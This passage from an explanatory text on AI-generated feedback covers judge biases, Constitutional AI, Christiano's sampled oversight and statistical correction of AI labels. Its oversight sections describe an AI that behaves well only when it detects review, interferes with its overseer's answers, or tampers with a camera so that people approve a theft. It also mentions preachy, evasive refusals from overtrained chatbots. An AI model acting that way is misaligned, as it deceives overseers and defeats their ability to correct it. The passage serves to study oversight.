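The two papers seem to conflict on position bias, but they tested it differently. Soumik found almost no bias, with scores of 0.04 or less, but showed the judges two identical answers, so a judge only had to notice the match and declare a tie. Zhou's team, which lists position among the most persistent problems, used pairs of different answers, where a slight preference for one position can decide the result if the answers are close in quality. Judging each pair in both orders is still a sensible precaution.

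Swapping the order of the answers cannot reveal a bias towards particular qualities in them. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, looked for such a bias using 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They asked language models to write answers aimed at four levels of user engagement, and compared these with real answers at each level. To raise engagement, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. Among real answers, engagement was associated more with emotion and memorable expression, and slightly less with explicit reasoning. The study measures what models write rather than how they judge, and a popular answer is not always a good one. Still, it suggests that a model's estimate of what people like can be systematically wrong.

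Human labellers have biases too, but a dataset usually combines many people's judgments, so one contractor's preference for bullet points affects only a small share of the labels. The same bias in an AI judge affects every label. Liu and colleagues note that statisticians have developed ways to correct such a bias with a small number of human labels.

### Constitutional AI, step by step

An AI judge needs some standard for choosing between answers. Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, proposed writing the standard down as a list of principles. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used this method to make a helpful chatbot less harmful:

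1. Crowd workers wrote 42,496 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and a language model wrote another 140,335.
2. A chatbot trained only to be helpful answered them. Asked how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app.
3. The program had the chatbot criticise its answer according to a principle and then rewrite it. It did this four times per prompt, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time.
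4. A language model learned to imitate the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
5. This new model wrote two answers to each provocative prompt.
6. A judge read both answers and a principle, again drawn at random from a list of 16, and its probabilities for "A" and "B" became the label.
7. A reward model learned from these labels together with human labels on helpfulness, and reinforcement learning proceeded as usual.

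The first four steps produce text to imitate, and the AI preference labels come only from step 6. Under one principle, the judge has to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". Nobody defines these words for the judge, so it has to rely on what it learned in training.

The paper's abstract describes the list of principles as the only human oversight, but this applies only to harmlessness. People supplied 135,296 comparisons on helpfulness, about 43% of the labels for the reward model, while the judge supplied 182,831 on harmlessness. The chatbot in step 2 had also learned from human labels, and people wrote the principles, many of the prompts and the worked examples shown to the judge.

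When the judge reasoned before answering, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and the policy learned to give extreme responses. Bai and colleagues therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 60% corresponds to a reward gap of only about 0.41, so the labels recorded which answer the judge rated better but little about the size of the difference.

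Crowd workers rated the resulting models as more harmless than a model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. This was not a clean test of AI against human labellers, because the two sets of labels reflected different aims. The human labels came from an earlier project, which had probably rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". By the final evaluation, Anthropic wanted chatbots to explain their objections. The AI labels reflected this new aim, and Anthropic told the evaluators to prefer such answers. The result does show a practical advantage of written principles. When the aim changes, developers can rewrite the principles and generate new labels, whereas existing human labels still reflect the old aim.

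### Anthropic's 2026 constitution

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. According to the announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic uses the document at various stages of training, and Claude uses it to produce data that can help train future versions. This data includes conversations, responses that fit the document's values and "rankings of possible responses". AI labels based on written principles thus remain part of the process, though the announcement does not give the shares of labels that come from AI and from people.

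The new approach leaves more to the judge. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith say that Anthropic generally favours good judgement over strict rules, with a few absolute prohibitions. A document that asks a model to weigh honesty against compassion settles fewer comparisons in advance than a strict rule does, so the label depends more on how the model interprets the document.

Askell wrote most of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) and Carlsmith wrote significant parts, but several Claude models also contributed, and Anthropic asks current models for feedback on the document. In it, Anthropic also promises to work with Claude to find reasons to update the norms it trains Claude on.

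### Human feedback at one remove?

An AI label is arguably still human feedback, only less direct, because the judge learned from human-written text and follows human-written instructions. Bai's team also points out that in ordinary training on human feedback, the reward already comes from a model rather than from immediate human oversight.

Training an AI judge on human text is not enough to make its labels human feedback. The policy also learned from human text, so by the same reasoning the two answers being compared would be human feedback too. The text also doesn't include a judgment of which answer is better, and a judge trained on it can have preferences that people lack, as Soumik's markdown test suggests.

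Instructions written by people are a better reason to count a label as human feedback, but the label also depends on the model that interprets them. Lee's large and small judges did the same task, yet their agreement with people differed by 15 percentage points.

The comparison with reward models is partly right, but a reward model's scores still depend on people's verdicts taken together. An AI judge's label would favour the polite answer to the student even if everyone who read both answers preferred the curt one.

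Defenders of AI labels can reply that people can change the rules. Bai's team did so after overtrained models became preachy, telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in response to hostile prompts. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or exaggerated responses, and the behaviour seemed to improve. In one respect, this gave them far more influence than a labeller who changes a single label, because a new principle can change many thousands.

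The developer's ability to edit the principles is real human control, but it doesn't make the labels human feedback. A game's score doesn't become human feedback just because someone can rewrite the rules. Editing a principle is also a clumsy way to correct a particular verdict. The developer has to notice the error, find wording that fixes it and check that the new wording hasn't reversed correct verdicts. Only the developer can make the edit, whereas each of InstructGPT's contractors could decide individual comparisons.

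The human feedback in this example is the revision of the principles. The researchers read what the model had written and changed the principles because they disliked it. They were judging the policy's general behaviour, and the AI judge then applied their judgement when it produced the labels. Whether such control is enough to count as oversight depends on how often people look at the results and what they can do about them.

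## Predicting the person and asking only sometimes

A developer who rewrites an AI judge's principles changes many labels at once but sees few individual cases. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiments with live comparisons, proposed another way to cover many cases with little human attention. *Human in counterfactual loop*, his undated essay on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI safety, describes a scheme in which a program predicts a person's judgement in every case and the person judges only a tiny random share of them. "Counterfactual" refers to what the person would have said if the system had asked.

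Predicting a person's feedback and asking for it only sometimes is the clearest case for separating human feedback from the person's presence, because there is an argument that the person's views still govern what the system does when they are absent.

### A coin and a prediction

Christiano has in mind systems that trade assets, operate heavy machinery or fight wars. A person can give such a system its orders, or watch it and step in when necessary, but both require the person to keep up with the machine. In his scheme, the system does the following whenever it needs feedback:

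1. It flips a biased coin that rarely comes up heads. His example is a chance of 0.001%.
2. On heads, a person receives the relevant context and gives a judgement, possibly long after the system has acted.
3. On heads or tails, the system predicts what the person would say if consulted, and acts on that prediction.

The prediction in step 3 is a *predicted judgement*, and the whole arrangement is *sampled oversight*. The person's answer mainly serves to check the predictor and train it for later decisions. It need not affect the decision the person was asked about.

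For a chatbot, the scheme would predict which answer the overseer prefers in every pair, and she would also judge about one pair in 100,000 herself. Only her own judgements pass the changed-judgement test. If Christiano's argument works, this matters little, because the predicted labels would nearly always be the ones she would have given.

He gives two reasons for never reducing the chance of heads to zero. The first is that people who are hardly ever consulted may forget how to do their job, although in a warehouse with thousands of machines, one person could stay in practice by reviewing a few decisions a day. The second is that the predictor needs data. A capable predictor could need little, since someone who has heard "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess how the speaker would react to a plan that involves dropping them. A weak predictor might have to consult the person regularly,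 but many similar machines could share the answers.

Christiano considers going further by never training Bob as an overseer and instead asking a very capable system to predict what Bob would say if he had been trained. That would remove the only direct check on the predictions.

### Why a small sample might be enough

The argument for sampled oversight has four steps:

1. The system cannot foresee the coin.
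2. The sampled cases are therefore typical of all cases.
3. A system that predicts the person well on the sample therefore predicts the person well overall.
4. Any failure is either a wrong prediction or a mistake that the person would also have made.

The second and third steps rest on a short calculation. Let q be the chance of heads and ℓ the penalty for a wrong prediction in some case. Count ℓ/q if the coin comes up heads and 0 if it comes up tails. The average count is

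q × (ℓ/q) + (1 − q) × 0 = ℓ.

The sampled penalties therefore add up, on average, to the right total over all cases. This holds even if cases differ from one another or change from month to month. It requires only that the system commit to each prediction without knowing how the coin will land, and that the score use the prediction made before the system learned the person's answer. If the score used a later prediction, the system could score well by memorising the answer.

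Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023) cite a related result from prediction theory in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*. When the cases may be as unhelpful as possible, the best way to decide which labels to collect is to flip a coin, regardless of what has happened so far.

### Can the system foresee the coin?

This premise is the easiest to satisfy because good random number generators are readily available. But signals other than the coin could reveal the result. If the system can detect that a reviewer is on duty, or that a sampled case triggers extra logging before it acts, it has some information about which cases a person will see. It could then hide bad behaviour by behaving well only in those cases. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* raises the same concern about training, where an intelligent system may avoid acting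 catastrophically when a situation looks like a test. Delayed consultation helps because the reviewer can get involved after the system has acted.

A system might also interfere with the person's answer or with the code that responds to it. Christiano agrees, but notes that every form of oversight needs the system to have no motive to exclude people. He regards the predictor as one more point of failure among many.

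### How well can a program predict a person?

Christiano argues that with a strong predictor, sampled oversight may be better than live supervision. A reviewer can spend hours on a single sampled case, rather than the seconds available when supervising a fast machine live, and the machine acts on a prediction of the more careful answer. A group could also do the reviewing, and he mentions a whole democracy as the extreme case.

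He proposes recording the circumstances of some decisions, having people deliberate about them at length, and checking whether the AI's prediction or a person's quick reaction comes closer to the result. If the AI's prediction is closer, he thinks the objection to automated decisions becomes much weaker. He would then accept sampled oversight as an answer to the most common human-rights concerns about autonomous weapons, though he worries more that such weapons would make it cheap to kill people.

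Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tried to build a dataset for predicting slow judgements. Volunteers estimated, for example, how likely it was that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They answered within 15 seconds, then had another minute to revise, and then three more minutes. In a second task, they judged whether political statements were true and could search the web. The slow answers were more accurate than the fast ones, but by less than the team had hoped.

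Predicting the slow answers was harder still. Compared with always guessing 50%, the best program reduced the squared error by about 29% on the estimates and 10% on the political statements. It pooled different people's answers to the same question and did not use the question's wording or the identity of the person answering. It would therefore have been useless for cases nobody had yet judged, which are nearly all cases under sampled oversight. Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was too flawed to be a good test.

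Language models have since become much better at this. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) discusses "digital twins", language models that predict a person's next answers from a long record of earlier ones. In one project the twins were right 71.7% of the time, about 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. Another project, which used interviews, reached 86% of people's own consistency.

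However, Wang's team found that twins can reproduce the average result of an experiment while providing little information about which individuals differ from the average. Shuffling the predictions among the participants would leave the average unchanged but remove any information about individuals. Newer models and richer personal records improved some of the team's measures but did not reliably fix this problem.

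How much this matters for oversight depends on the decision. If almost any sensible person would object to a plan, a good model of the typical person is enough. But if the overseer was chosen for expertise or values that most people lack, the predictor may replace her judgement with the common one in the cases where hers was most needed.

### Ten disasters in ten million decisions

Random sampling is good for detecting common errors but can easily miss rare ones. Suppose a system makes 10 million decisions and consults a person on each with Christiano's probability of 0.001%, or about 100 times in total. If all 100 predictions match the person's answers, we can be 95% confident that the system mispredicts fewer than about 3% of cases, which still allows almost 300,000 errors.

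Asking the person 100 times is enough for some purposes. Accuracy estimated from a random sample of 100 comparisons has a standard error of about five percentage points, so a sample of that size would probably have revealed the 15-point drop in the accuracy of Meta's September reward model.

Now suppose that 10 of the 10 million decisions are disastrous and that the person would have objected to all of them. The chance that the coin picks out even one is

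1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10 ≈ 0.01%.

To have a 95% chance of sampling at least one, the system would need a sampling rate of

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%,

which means 2.6 million consultations. The table repeats the calculation for more common errors.

| Errors among 10 million decisions | Chance of sampling at least one at 0.001% | Consultations for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 2,600,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 30,000 |
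| 100,000 | 63% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | more than 99.99% | 30 |

Even when the system randomly selects a decision to ask the person about, it acts on its prediction without waiting for the answer, which may come much later. Asking therefore doesn't prevent a disastrous decision, but the system can learn from the answer before it faces a similar one.

The third step of the argument therefore holds for average performance and fails for rare, severe errors. Christiano takes up this distinction in a later essay, *low stakes alignment*, which calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. In that case a system can learn from its mistakes as it goes. The essay's target is a total loss, compared with a system that always does what people want, of at most about

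ρ × k × √T,

where ρ is the most that one decision can cost, k is the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from a given one, and T is the total number of decisions. With ρ = 1, k = 100 and T = 10 million, and ignoring constant factors, the loss is about 316,000, or 0.03 per decision. If a single decision can cost 1,000, the figure rises to about 32 per decision.

Slow deliberation also increases k in the formula. If the person takes a week to answer instead of an hour, the system makes many more decisions before it can learn from the answer. Careful judgement improves each label but lets an error continue for longer.

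### Looking where the trouble is

An obvious improvement is to consult the person more often about suspicious cases. Suppose a program flags 10,000 of the 10 million decisions, the person reviews all of them, and the coin gives each of the rest a 0.001% chance of review. If the flags catch nine of the ten disasters, the person sees those nine in about 10,100 consultations instead of millions. The tenth has only a 0.001% chance of being seen, and if the flags catch none, the person is no more likely to see a disaster than before.

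Targeting keeps the guarantee about averages as long as every case has a known, non-zero chance of review. The penalty in each sampled case is divided by that case's chance of review, so an error among the flagged decisions counts once and an error among the others counts 100,000 times. The estimated total is still right on average, but these large weights make it very unstable. If the program never samples the cases it considers safe, the guarantee no longer covers them.

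Castro and his co-authors work out how far the sampling chance can safely fall. Their program combines the predictions of several rules, which they call experts, and gives more weight to those that have done well. If x is the weighted share of experts predicting "yes", the chance of asking for the true answer can be close to

4x(1 − x).

When the experts are evenly split, the program always asks. When 90% are on one side, it asks 36% of the time, and when 99% are, it asks about 4% of the time. The program updates the weights using the same division by the sampling chance, and it keeps the worst-case guarantee it would have if it always asked.

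When one expert is better than all the others by a steady margin Δ, the number of questions grows with √n/Δ², where n is the number of decisions. For 10 million decisions and a margin of 0.1, this is roughly 316,000 questions, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the worst case, any method that achieves the best possible guarantee must ask about a fixed share of all decisions. The guarantee only compares the program with its best expert. If all the experts approve the same disastrous plan, no disagreement prompts a question, and the program can approve the plan without breaking the guarantee.

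*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a program that keeps several plausible models of a person and uses their disagreement to decide when to ask the person before acting. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it. If one model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the person approving a purchase and another assigns 0.7, the program approves with probability 0.7. It rejects with probability 0.1 (the lower of the two models' probabilities for rejection) and asks the person with the remaining probability of 0.2. It asks less often as the models' predictions converge.

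Cohen and colleagues prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the person in charge throughout, its probability with the program in charge also has an upper bound. This is much closer to what is needed to prevent rare disasters than a guarantee about averages. But the proof assumes that the program's initial models include the true description of the person, and that the programmers set a caution parameter low enough for the program to keep considering that description.

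The team illustrated the method with a simulated travel agent choosing restaurants for fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations clearly stop fitting their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the program consulted the agent about 487 times on average and no client left. Because most steps involved no client, the consultations covered about 4% of the recommendations, or 4,000 times Christiano's rate. The program also has to wait for the person's answer before acting, which loses the speed that made sampled oversight attractive.

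A developer can also look for disastrous failures before they happen in use. In *learning with catastrophes*, Christiano (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that it must not happen even once, and proposes searching for situations in which the system would cause one and training it on those. An exhaustive search is impossible, so he suggests using a second AI that tries to provoke failures. The Alignment Research Center points out that when catastrophic behaviour is extremely rare, finding an example can take too much computation to be practical. The developer also can't tell how often the failures found this way would happen in use without knowing how likely each situation is, and *online learning 2 bandit learning with catastrophes* warns that this may be hard to know.

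### When small errors add up

In a comment on Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, challenged the fourth step. Christiano had claimed that a system that mostly predicts the person will fail catastrophically only if it predicts wrongly or if a system that always asked would also have failed. Yudkowsky accepted this "so long as nothing goes wrong", but doubted that the systems worth building would predict people reliably at the most critical moments.

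One of his conditions is that the person behaves the same without having seen the previous 99 exchanges. But someone who has supervised a machine all day may notice that it has been edging towards something dangerous, while someone who sees only one decision in 100,000 may find any single step acceptable. The system could perfectly predict the person who sees one decision and still miss a danger that the all-day supervisor would have caught.

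His main worry was that small, systematic differences might add up to a disaster. Suppose a person would raise an important objection in at least one round out of 100. The best single guess for any given round is that the person says nothing, which is right about 99% of the time. A system that always guesses silence will never receive the objection.

The system can fix part of this problem simply by drawing an answer at random according to the probabilities it predicts, instead of always choosing the most likely answer. If the person has an independent 1% chance of objecting in each round, the system will then act on at least one objection in about 63% of 100-round stretches, as it would with the real person.

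Predicting an objection is harder if the person objects because a problem has been building up. Yudkowsky anticipates the reply that someone who has stayed silent for 99 rounds would almost certainly speak in the last, so predicting silence there would be a large error. He answers that a system with only partial understanding might make that error, and that there may be no last round, just a slow decline over a million rounds.

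The reply works only if both the predictor and the person asked in the sampled cases consider the whole history. Otherwise the person will judge each step on its own and confirm that it looks fine. Christiano expected prediction errors to look like ordinary misunderstandings of what people want, not like the pursuit of some alien goal. But in his essay on low stakes, he concedes that a situation can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand.

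Imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert, has a mathematical version of this problem. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) explains that a single mistake can take the learner into situations the expert never demonstrated, where it makes more mistakes. If the learner has an error rate of ε in the expert's own situations, its total number of mistakes over T steps can be as high as T²ε, not the Tε one might expect. For 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.01%, that is up to 100 mistakes instead of 0.1.

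Sampled oversight has an advantage here because it consults the person in randomly chosen situations that the system has reached, including those its own mistakes led to. The person's answers can therefore teach the system how to recover. At a rate of 0.001%, though, a 1,000-step task has only about a 1% chance of including a consultation, so this works only when the system can apply what it learns across many similar tasks.

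Yudkowsky also objected to a stronger claim of Christiano's, that with a sensible person in charge, a new catastrophe could happen only if the AI made a prediction that was obviously and badly wrong. He imagined ten barrels that the person can see into and the AI cannot. The first nine contain red balls, so the AI predicts that the person will say "red" for the tenth, which is full of white ones. The mistake is obvious to the person but reasonable given the AI's data. The AI would have no reason to flag the case for review, and the coin flip would almost certainly not select it.

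### When the person cannot tell

Even a perfect predictor reproduces the person's mistakes. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge the camera footage each plan is expected to produce. The AI searches for plans whose footage people will approve of. One such plan is to tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after a thief has taken it.

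*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* distinguishes two ways for a model to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" A *direct translator* reports what the AI's own information implies about the diamond. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage. Both give the same answers in easy cases, where people can tell what happened, so training on those cases may produce either. If the people who supply the answers ever make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because the simulator gives the same wrong answer.

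Under sampled oversight, the system is meant to learn a human simulator. The simulator correctly predicts that the person will approve the footage, and consulting the person more often, even every time, would confirm the prediction. The fourth step of the argument remains true, since the person would have made the same mistake, but it offers little reassurance once the system's plans go beyond what the person can assess. The robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object fooled live labellers in the same way.

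Christiano recognised the problem early. His work on the idea had received a $50,000 grant by 2016, when Kumar (2016) listed it in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*. The grant summary, given in Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), names two obstacles: wrong predictions of the operator can cause harm, and some domains are too complex for the operator to reason about unaided. More time for each case helps with the second, since a reviewer with a whole day can inspect the vault in person. For powerful systems, *learning with catastrophes* proposes that the judge be a team of people and AI that is more competent than the system under review.

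### What an ordinary reward model lacks

A reward model also predicts people's judgements, and the policy always trains on those predictions. The difference is mainly in how the human labels reach the policy.

| Condition | Sampled oversight | Reward model with stored labels | Live comparisons in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge the system's current behaviour | yes | no | yes |
| Every case has a known chance of a human verdict | yes | no | no |
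| People keep judging for as long as the system learns | yes | no | yes |
| The prediction concerns a particular overseer | yes | usually not | usually not |

With stored labels, the first three steps of the argument don't hold. People can't label a random sample of the policy's answers, because the labelling ends before the policy writes them. The labelled answers are therefore not typical of the current ones, and accuracy on them is weak evidence of accuracy now, which is how reward models come to fail under changed conditions. The fourth step still holds, because a bad answer with a high score is either one that people would have rejected or one that would have fooled them too. But without a random sample, nobody knows how common the first kind is.

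The 2017 design came closer because people saw about 0.55% of the policy's steps in the Atari games during training, 550 times Christiano's example rate. But the program chose the pairs on which its reward models disagreed most, rather than giving every pair a known chance of selection. The labels were useful for training, but the reward model's accuracy on them could not be used to estimate its accuracy on the other 99.45% of steps.

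Developers could supply the missing random check by repeatedly testing the reward model throughout training on a small random sample of the policy's current answers. Suppose the reward model overrates a certain kind of answer. A random sample of 100 comparisons would almost certainly include examples if the policy gave that kind of answer in one reply out of ten, but would almost certainly include none if it did so once in a million replies.

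## Correcting AI labels with a small human sample

A random sample of human verdicts shows how often an AI judge or a reward model errs. Developers can then subtract the error, which lets them label most pairs by machine and still aim at what people prefer.

### Subtracting the gap

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two answers. An AI judge compares 10,000 pairs and picks the longer answer in 62% of them. AI judges often overrate length, so this figure is probably too high. The developer then draws another 500 pairs at random from the same source, and both the judge and a person compare each one. On these pairs, the judge picks the longer answer 60% of the time and people pick it 52% of the time. The judge's figure is about 8 points too high, so the corrected estimate is

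62% − (60% − 52%) = 54%.

The *difference estimator* takes the AI average on the large set and subtracts the gap between the AI and human averages on the shared set. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia et al., 2026) traces the idea to survey sampling in the 1970s. Machine-learning researchers call a recent version prediction-powered inference.

The 62% and the 60% both estimate how often the judge picks the longer answer, and they differ only by chance. Over many repetitions, their difference averages out to zero, which leaves the human average. This is true of any judge, even one that picks at random. The judge's preferences affect only how much the estimate varies around that average.

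The corrected figure therefore meets the criterion Kaufmann and colleagues used for their survey, that human feedback be the only source of truth about the objective, even though people judged fewer than 5% of the pairs. Each of the 10,000 AI labels still fails the changed-judgement test, but if a person reversed one of the 500 human verdicts, the estimate would move by 0.2 points.

### What the AI labels add

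AI labels make the estimate more precise if the judge usually agrees with people. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the variance of the estimate as

Var(AI) / N + Var(AI − human) / n,

where N is the number of pairs that only the AI judged and n the number that both judged. Each verdict counts as 1 if it favours the longer answer and 0 if it doesn't.

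Suppose the judge and the people disagree on 20% of the 500 shared pairs. In 14% only the judge picks the longer answer, and in 6% only the person does, which produces the 8-point gap. The variance of the difference is 0.20 − 0.08² = 0.1936, and the variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. The estimate then has a variance of

0.24 / 10,000 + 0.1936 / 500 ≈ 0.00041,

compared with 0.52 × 0.48 / 500 ≈ 0.00050 for the human verdicts alone. With the judge's help, the 500 human labels do the work of about 607. The standard error falls only from 2.2 to 2.0 percentage points, which is a poor return on more than 10,000 AI verdicts.

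If all the disagreement runs one way, the judge picks the longer answer whenever people do, and also in another 8% of pairs. Its bias is the same as before, but the variance of the difference falls to 0.08 − 0.08² = 0.0736, and the 500 human labels give as precise an estimate as about 1,460 would alone. A consistent bias is easier to measure and remove because it lacks the noise of scattered disagreement, which only more human labels can reduce.

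With enough scattered disagreement, correction does more harm than good. If the judge and the people disagreed on 30% of pairs, 19% one way and 11% the other, the 500 labels would do the work of only about 408, so the developer would do better to ignore the judge. The remedy is to take a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the plain human average. The best weight for the corrected estimate is

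λ = Cov(AI, human) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(AI)],

where Cov is the covariance, which measures how far the two verdicts move together. With 20% disagreement, λ is about 0.59, the estimate becomes 53.2%, and the 500 labels do the work of about 767. With 30% disagreement, λ falls to 0.39 and the labels are worth about 590.

Adding more AI labels soon stops helping, because they can multiply the value of the human labels by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the AI and human verdicts. In the example with 20% disagreement, an unlimited supply of AI labels would raise the sample's value from the equivalent of 767 human labels to only about 788.

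### Why AI verdicts alone cannot reveal the bias

A developer who knows that the judge favors long answers still can't subtract that preference without human labels. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove that the judge's comparisons don't contain the necessary information.

The usual method gives each answer a quality score and adds a bonus, c, to every long answer. The fitted value of c is meant to measure the judge's bias, but raising the quality of every long answer by some amount and lowering c by the same amount leaves every predicted verdict unchanged. A judge that overrates long answers therefore produces the same data as an unbiased judge would if long answers were better. In one of the team's experiments, collecting 26 times as many comparisons added no information about c.

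A program that removes length bias from such data has to assume that length and quality are unrelated. The correction helped on test answers that the team built to meet this assumption. Five inexpensive AI judges had to find the five best of 30 answers, and the correction raised the share they found by 20 to 32 percentage points, though the gain was statistically clear for only two of the judges. On SummEval, a set of human-rated summaries, longer summaries tended to have higher ratings, and the correction lowered the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43%.

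A developer can use a few comparisons with trusted labels to decide whether to apply such a correction. Under Xu and colleagues' rule, the developer applies it only if the corrected scores agree with the trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected ones do. With ten or more trusted labels, the rule never allowed a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, although the sample can't rule out an error rate of up to 6%. The rule also blocked many useful corrections, and even with 40 trusted labels it allowed them only 59% of the time.

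A developer can also measure a judge's length bias without human labels by having it compare a short and a long version of the same content. Any preference must then come from the length. This method tests one suspected bias at a time. The difference estimator doesn't require the developer to identify biases in advance, because the human sample measures the gap between AI and human labels regardless of its cause.

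### The debiased DPO loss

Xia and colleagues apply the same subtraction to direct preference optimisation. Let d be the difference between the rewards that the policy implies for the two answers, and let z be 1 if the label favours the first answer and 0 if it favours the second. The DPO loss for one pair is then

ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^d) − z × d.

The label appears only in the last term, as a plain multiple of d. Correcting the average label therefore corrects the average loss.

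Their debiased loss is A − B, where

A = average of ℓ(AI label) over the N pairs that only the AI judged,

B = average of w × [ℓ(AI label) − ℓ(human label)] over the n pairs that people judged.

The first term is ordinary DPO on AI labels. The second also uses the AI judge's labels for the pairs that people compared. If the AI and the person agree on a pair, the bracket is zero. If the AI prefers the curt reply about the late assignment and the person prefers the polite one, the bracket equals d, the polite reply's lead. Since the loss subtracts B, training widens that lead.

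In the running example, 73 people in 100 prefer the polite answer. Suppose the AI judge picks it only 60 times in 100. Training on AI labels alone would give a reward gap of about 0.41. The correction adds the missing 13 percentage points, which brings the gap back to about 1.

The weight w adjusts for human-labelled answers that came from a different model than the AI-labelled ones, such as those in an old public dataset. It is the product of two ratios, one for each answer in the pair. Each ratio is the answer's probability under the model that wrote the AI-labelled answers, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the human-labelled ones. A pair counts four times as much if both answers are twice as likely under the first model, and a quarter as much if both are half as likely. Xia's team estimated these ratios by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart.

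This method's guarantee depends on several assumptions. The human labels must be accurate and follow the Bradley–Terry model, and some policy in the class being trained must be able to represent the true reward. Both sets of pairs must have the same mix of prompts. The model that wrote the answers in the human-labelled pairs must also be able to write any answer that the model behind the other set writes, because weighting cannot correct for kinds of answers that people never compared.

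Under these conditions, the trained policy's shortfall in reward is at most proportional to

(v/N)^(1/4) + (vν/n)^(1/4) + √ν × (error in the weights),

where v measures the complexity of the policy and ν is the rate at which the AI and people disagree. Human labels enter through the middle term. A judge that disagrees with people half as often needs half as many human labels for the same guarantee. The fourth root makes progress slow, since halving the middle term takes 16 times as many human labels. Under stricter conditions the fourth roots become square roots, and four times as many are enough.

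### Tests of the corrected loss

In their experiments, Xia and colleagues gave each of three AI judges a different known bias. One favoured whichever film review came first when two were close, one favoured longer summaries, and one favoured chat answers that it was itself likely to write. A sentiment classifier replaced human labellers for film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 replaced them for summaries and chat, so no people labelled any data. Clean labels from these substitutes made up 20% of the data for the first two methods in the table.

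| Task | Judge's agreement with the stand-in | Plain DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on clean labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 63.0% | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | 63.1% | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Chat answers | 67.1% | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The last three columns show how often the stand-in preferred the trained model's text to a fixed alternative. Correction closed 29% to 55% of the gap between mixed and clean labels. When GPT-6 Luna, which had no part in the labelling, judged the summaries and chat answers instead, the gains shrank to 2.2 and 1.6 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller gains could be partly due to chance.

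On summaries, debiased DPO with 10% clean labels won 73.4% of comparisons, slightly more than plain DPO with 30% (72.5%). GPT-6 Luna rated the two about equal. In this test, the correction helped about as much as tripling the number of clean labels.

Reweighting made little difference to Debiased DPO, whose win rate was 74.6% with the estimated weights and 74.0% without them. But the team had limited the weights to between 0.8 and 1.25 for stability, so reweighting could hardly have had a large effect.

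Correction was less reliable for a second method in the paper, which trains on fresh answers from the current policy. With 30% clean labels, GPT-6 Luna preferred the corrected version's summaries 63.5% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the uncorrected version. A fixed human sample may become harder to reweight as the policy's answers become less like those in the sample.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, tested a similar loss with labels from real people. They trained two image generators on 5,000 pairs of pictures. People had labelled 1,250 of the pairs, and an AI model had labelled the rest. The AI agreed with people on about 83% of pairs. On an automatic measure of human preference, the smaller generator scored 21.76 with the human labels alone and 21.71 when the AI labels were added without correction, so the extra labels made it slightly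 worse. With correction it scored 21.91, about the same as the 21.88 it reached when people had labelled all 5,000 pairs.

About 20 people then compared the pictures without knowing which model had made them. Leaving out ties, they preferred the corrected model to the one trained on mixed labels 54.1% of the time. They preferred the model trained entirely on human labels to the corrected one 54.0% of the time. People therefore noticed a loss of quality that the automatic measure did not detect, but the corrected model came close to the fully human-labeled one with a quarter of the human labels.

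The gains were smaller on a second dataset, where the AI already agreed with people on about 93% of pairs, so there was less to correct. With correction, even an AI model that matched people only half the time led to nearly the same score as the one that matched them 83% of the time.

### At most twice the value

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how much correction can help when developers evaluate a model. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many AI labels there are.

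Consider a model that answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge whose marks are also 90% accurate. The developer wants to estimate the model's accuracy. The best case for correction is a judge that fails all of the wrong answers, which are 10% of the total, and also fails another 10% that are right. An answer that passes is then certainly right. Among the 20% that fail, half are right and half are wrong, and only human labels can establish that split. The remaining variance per human label is

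0.20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05,

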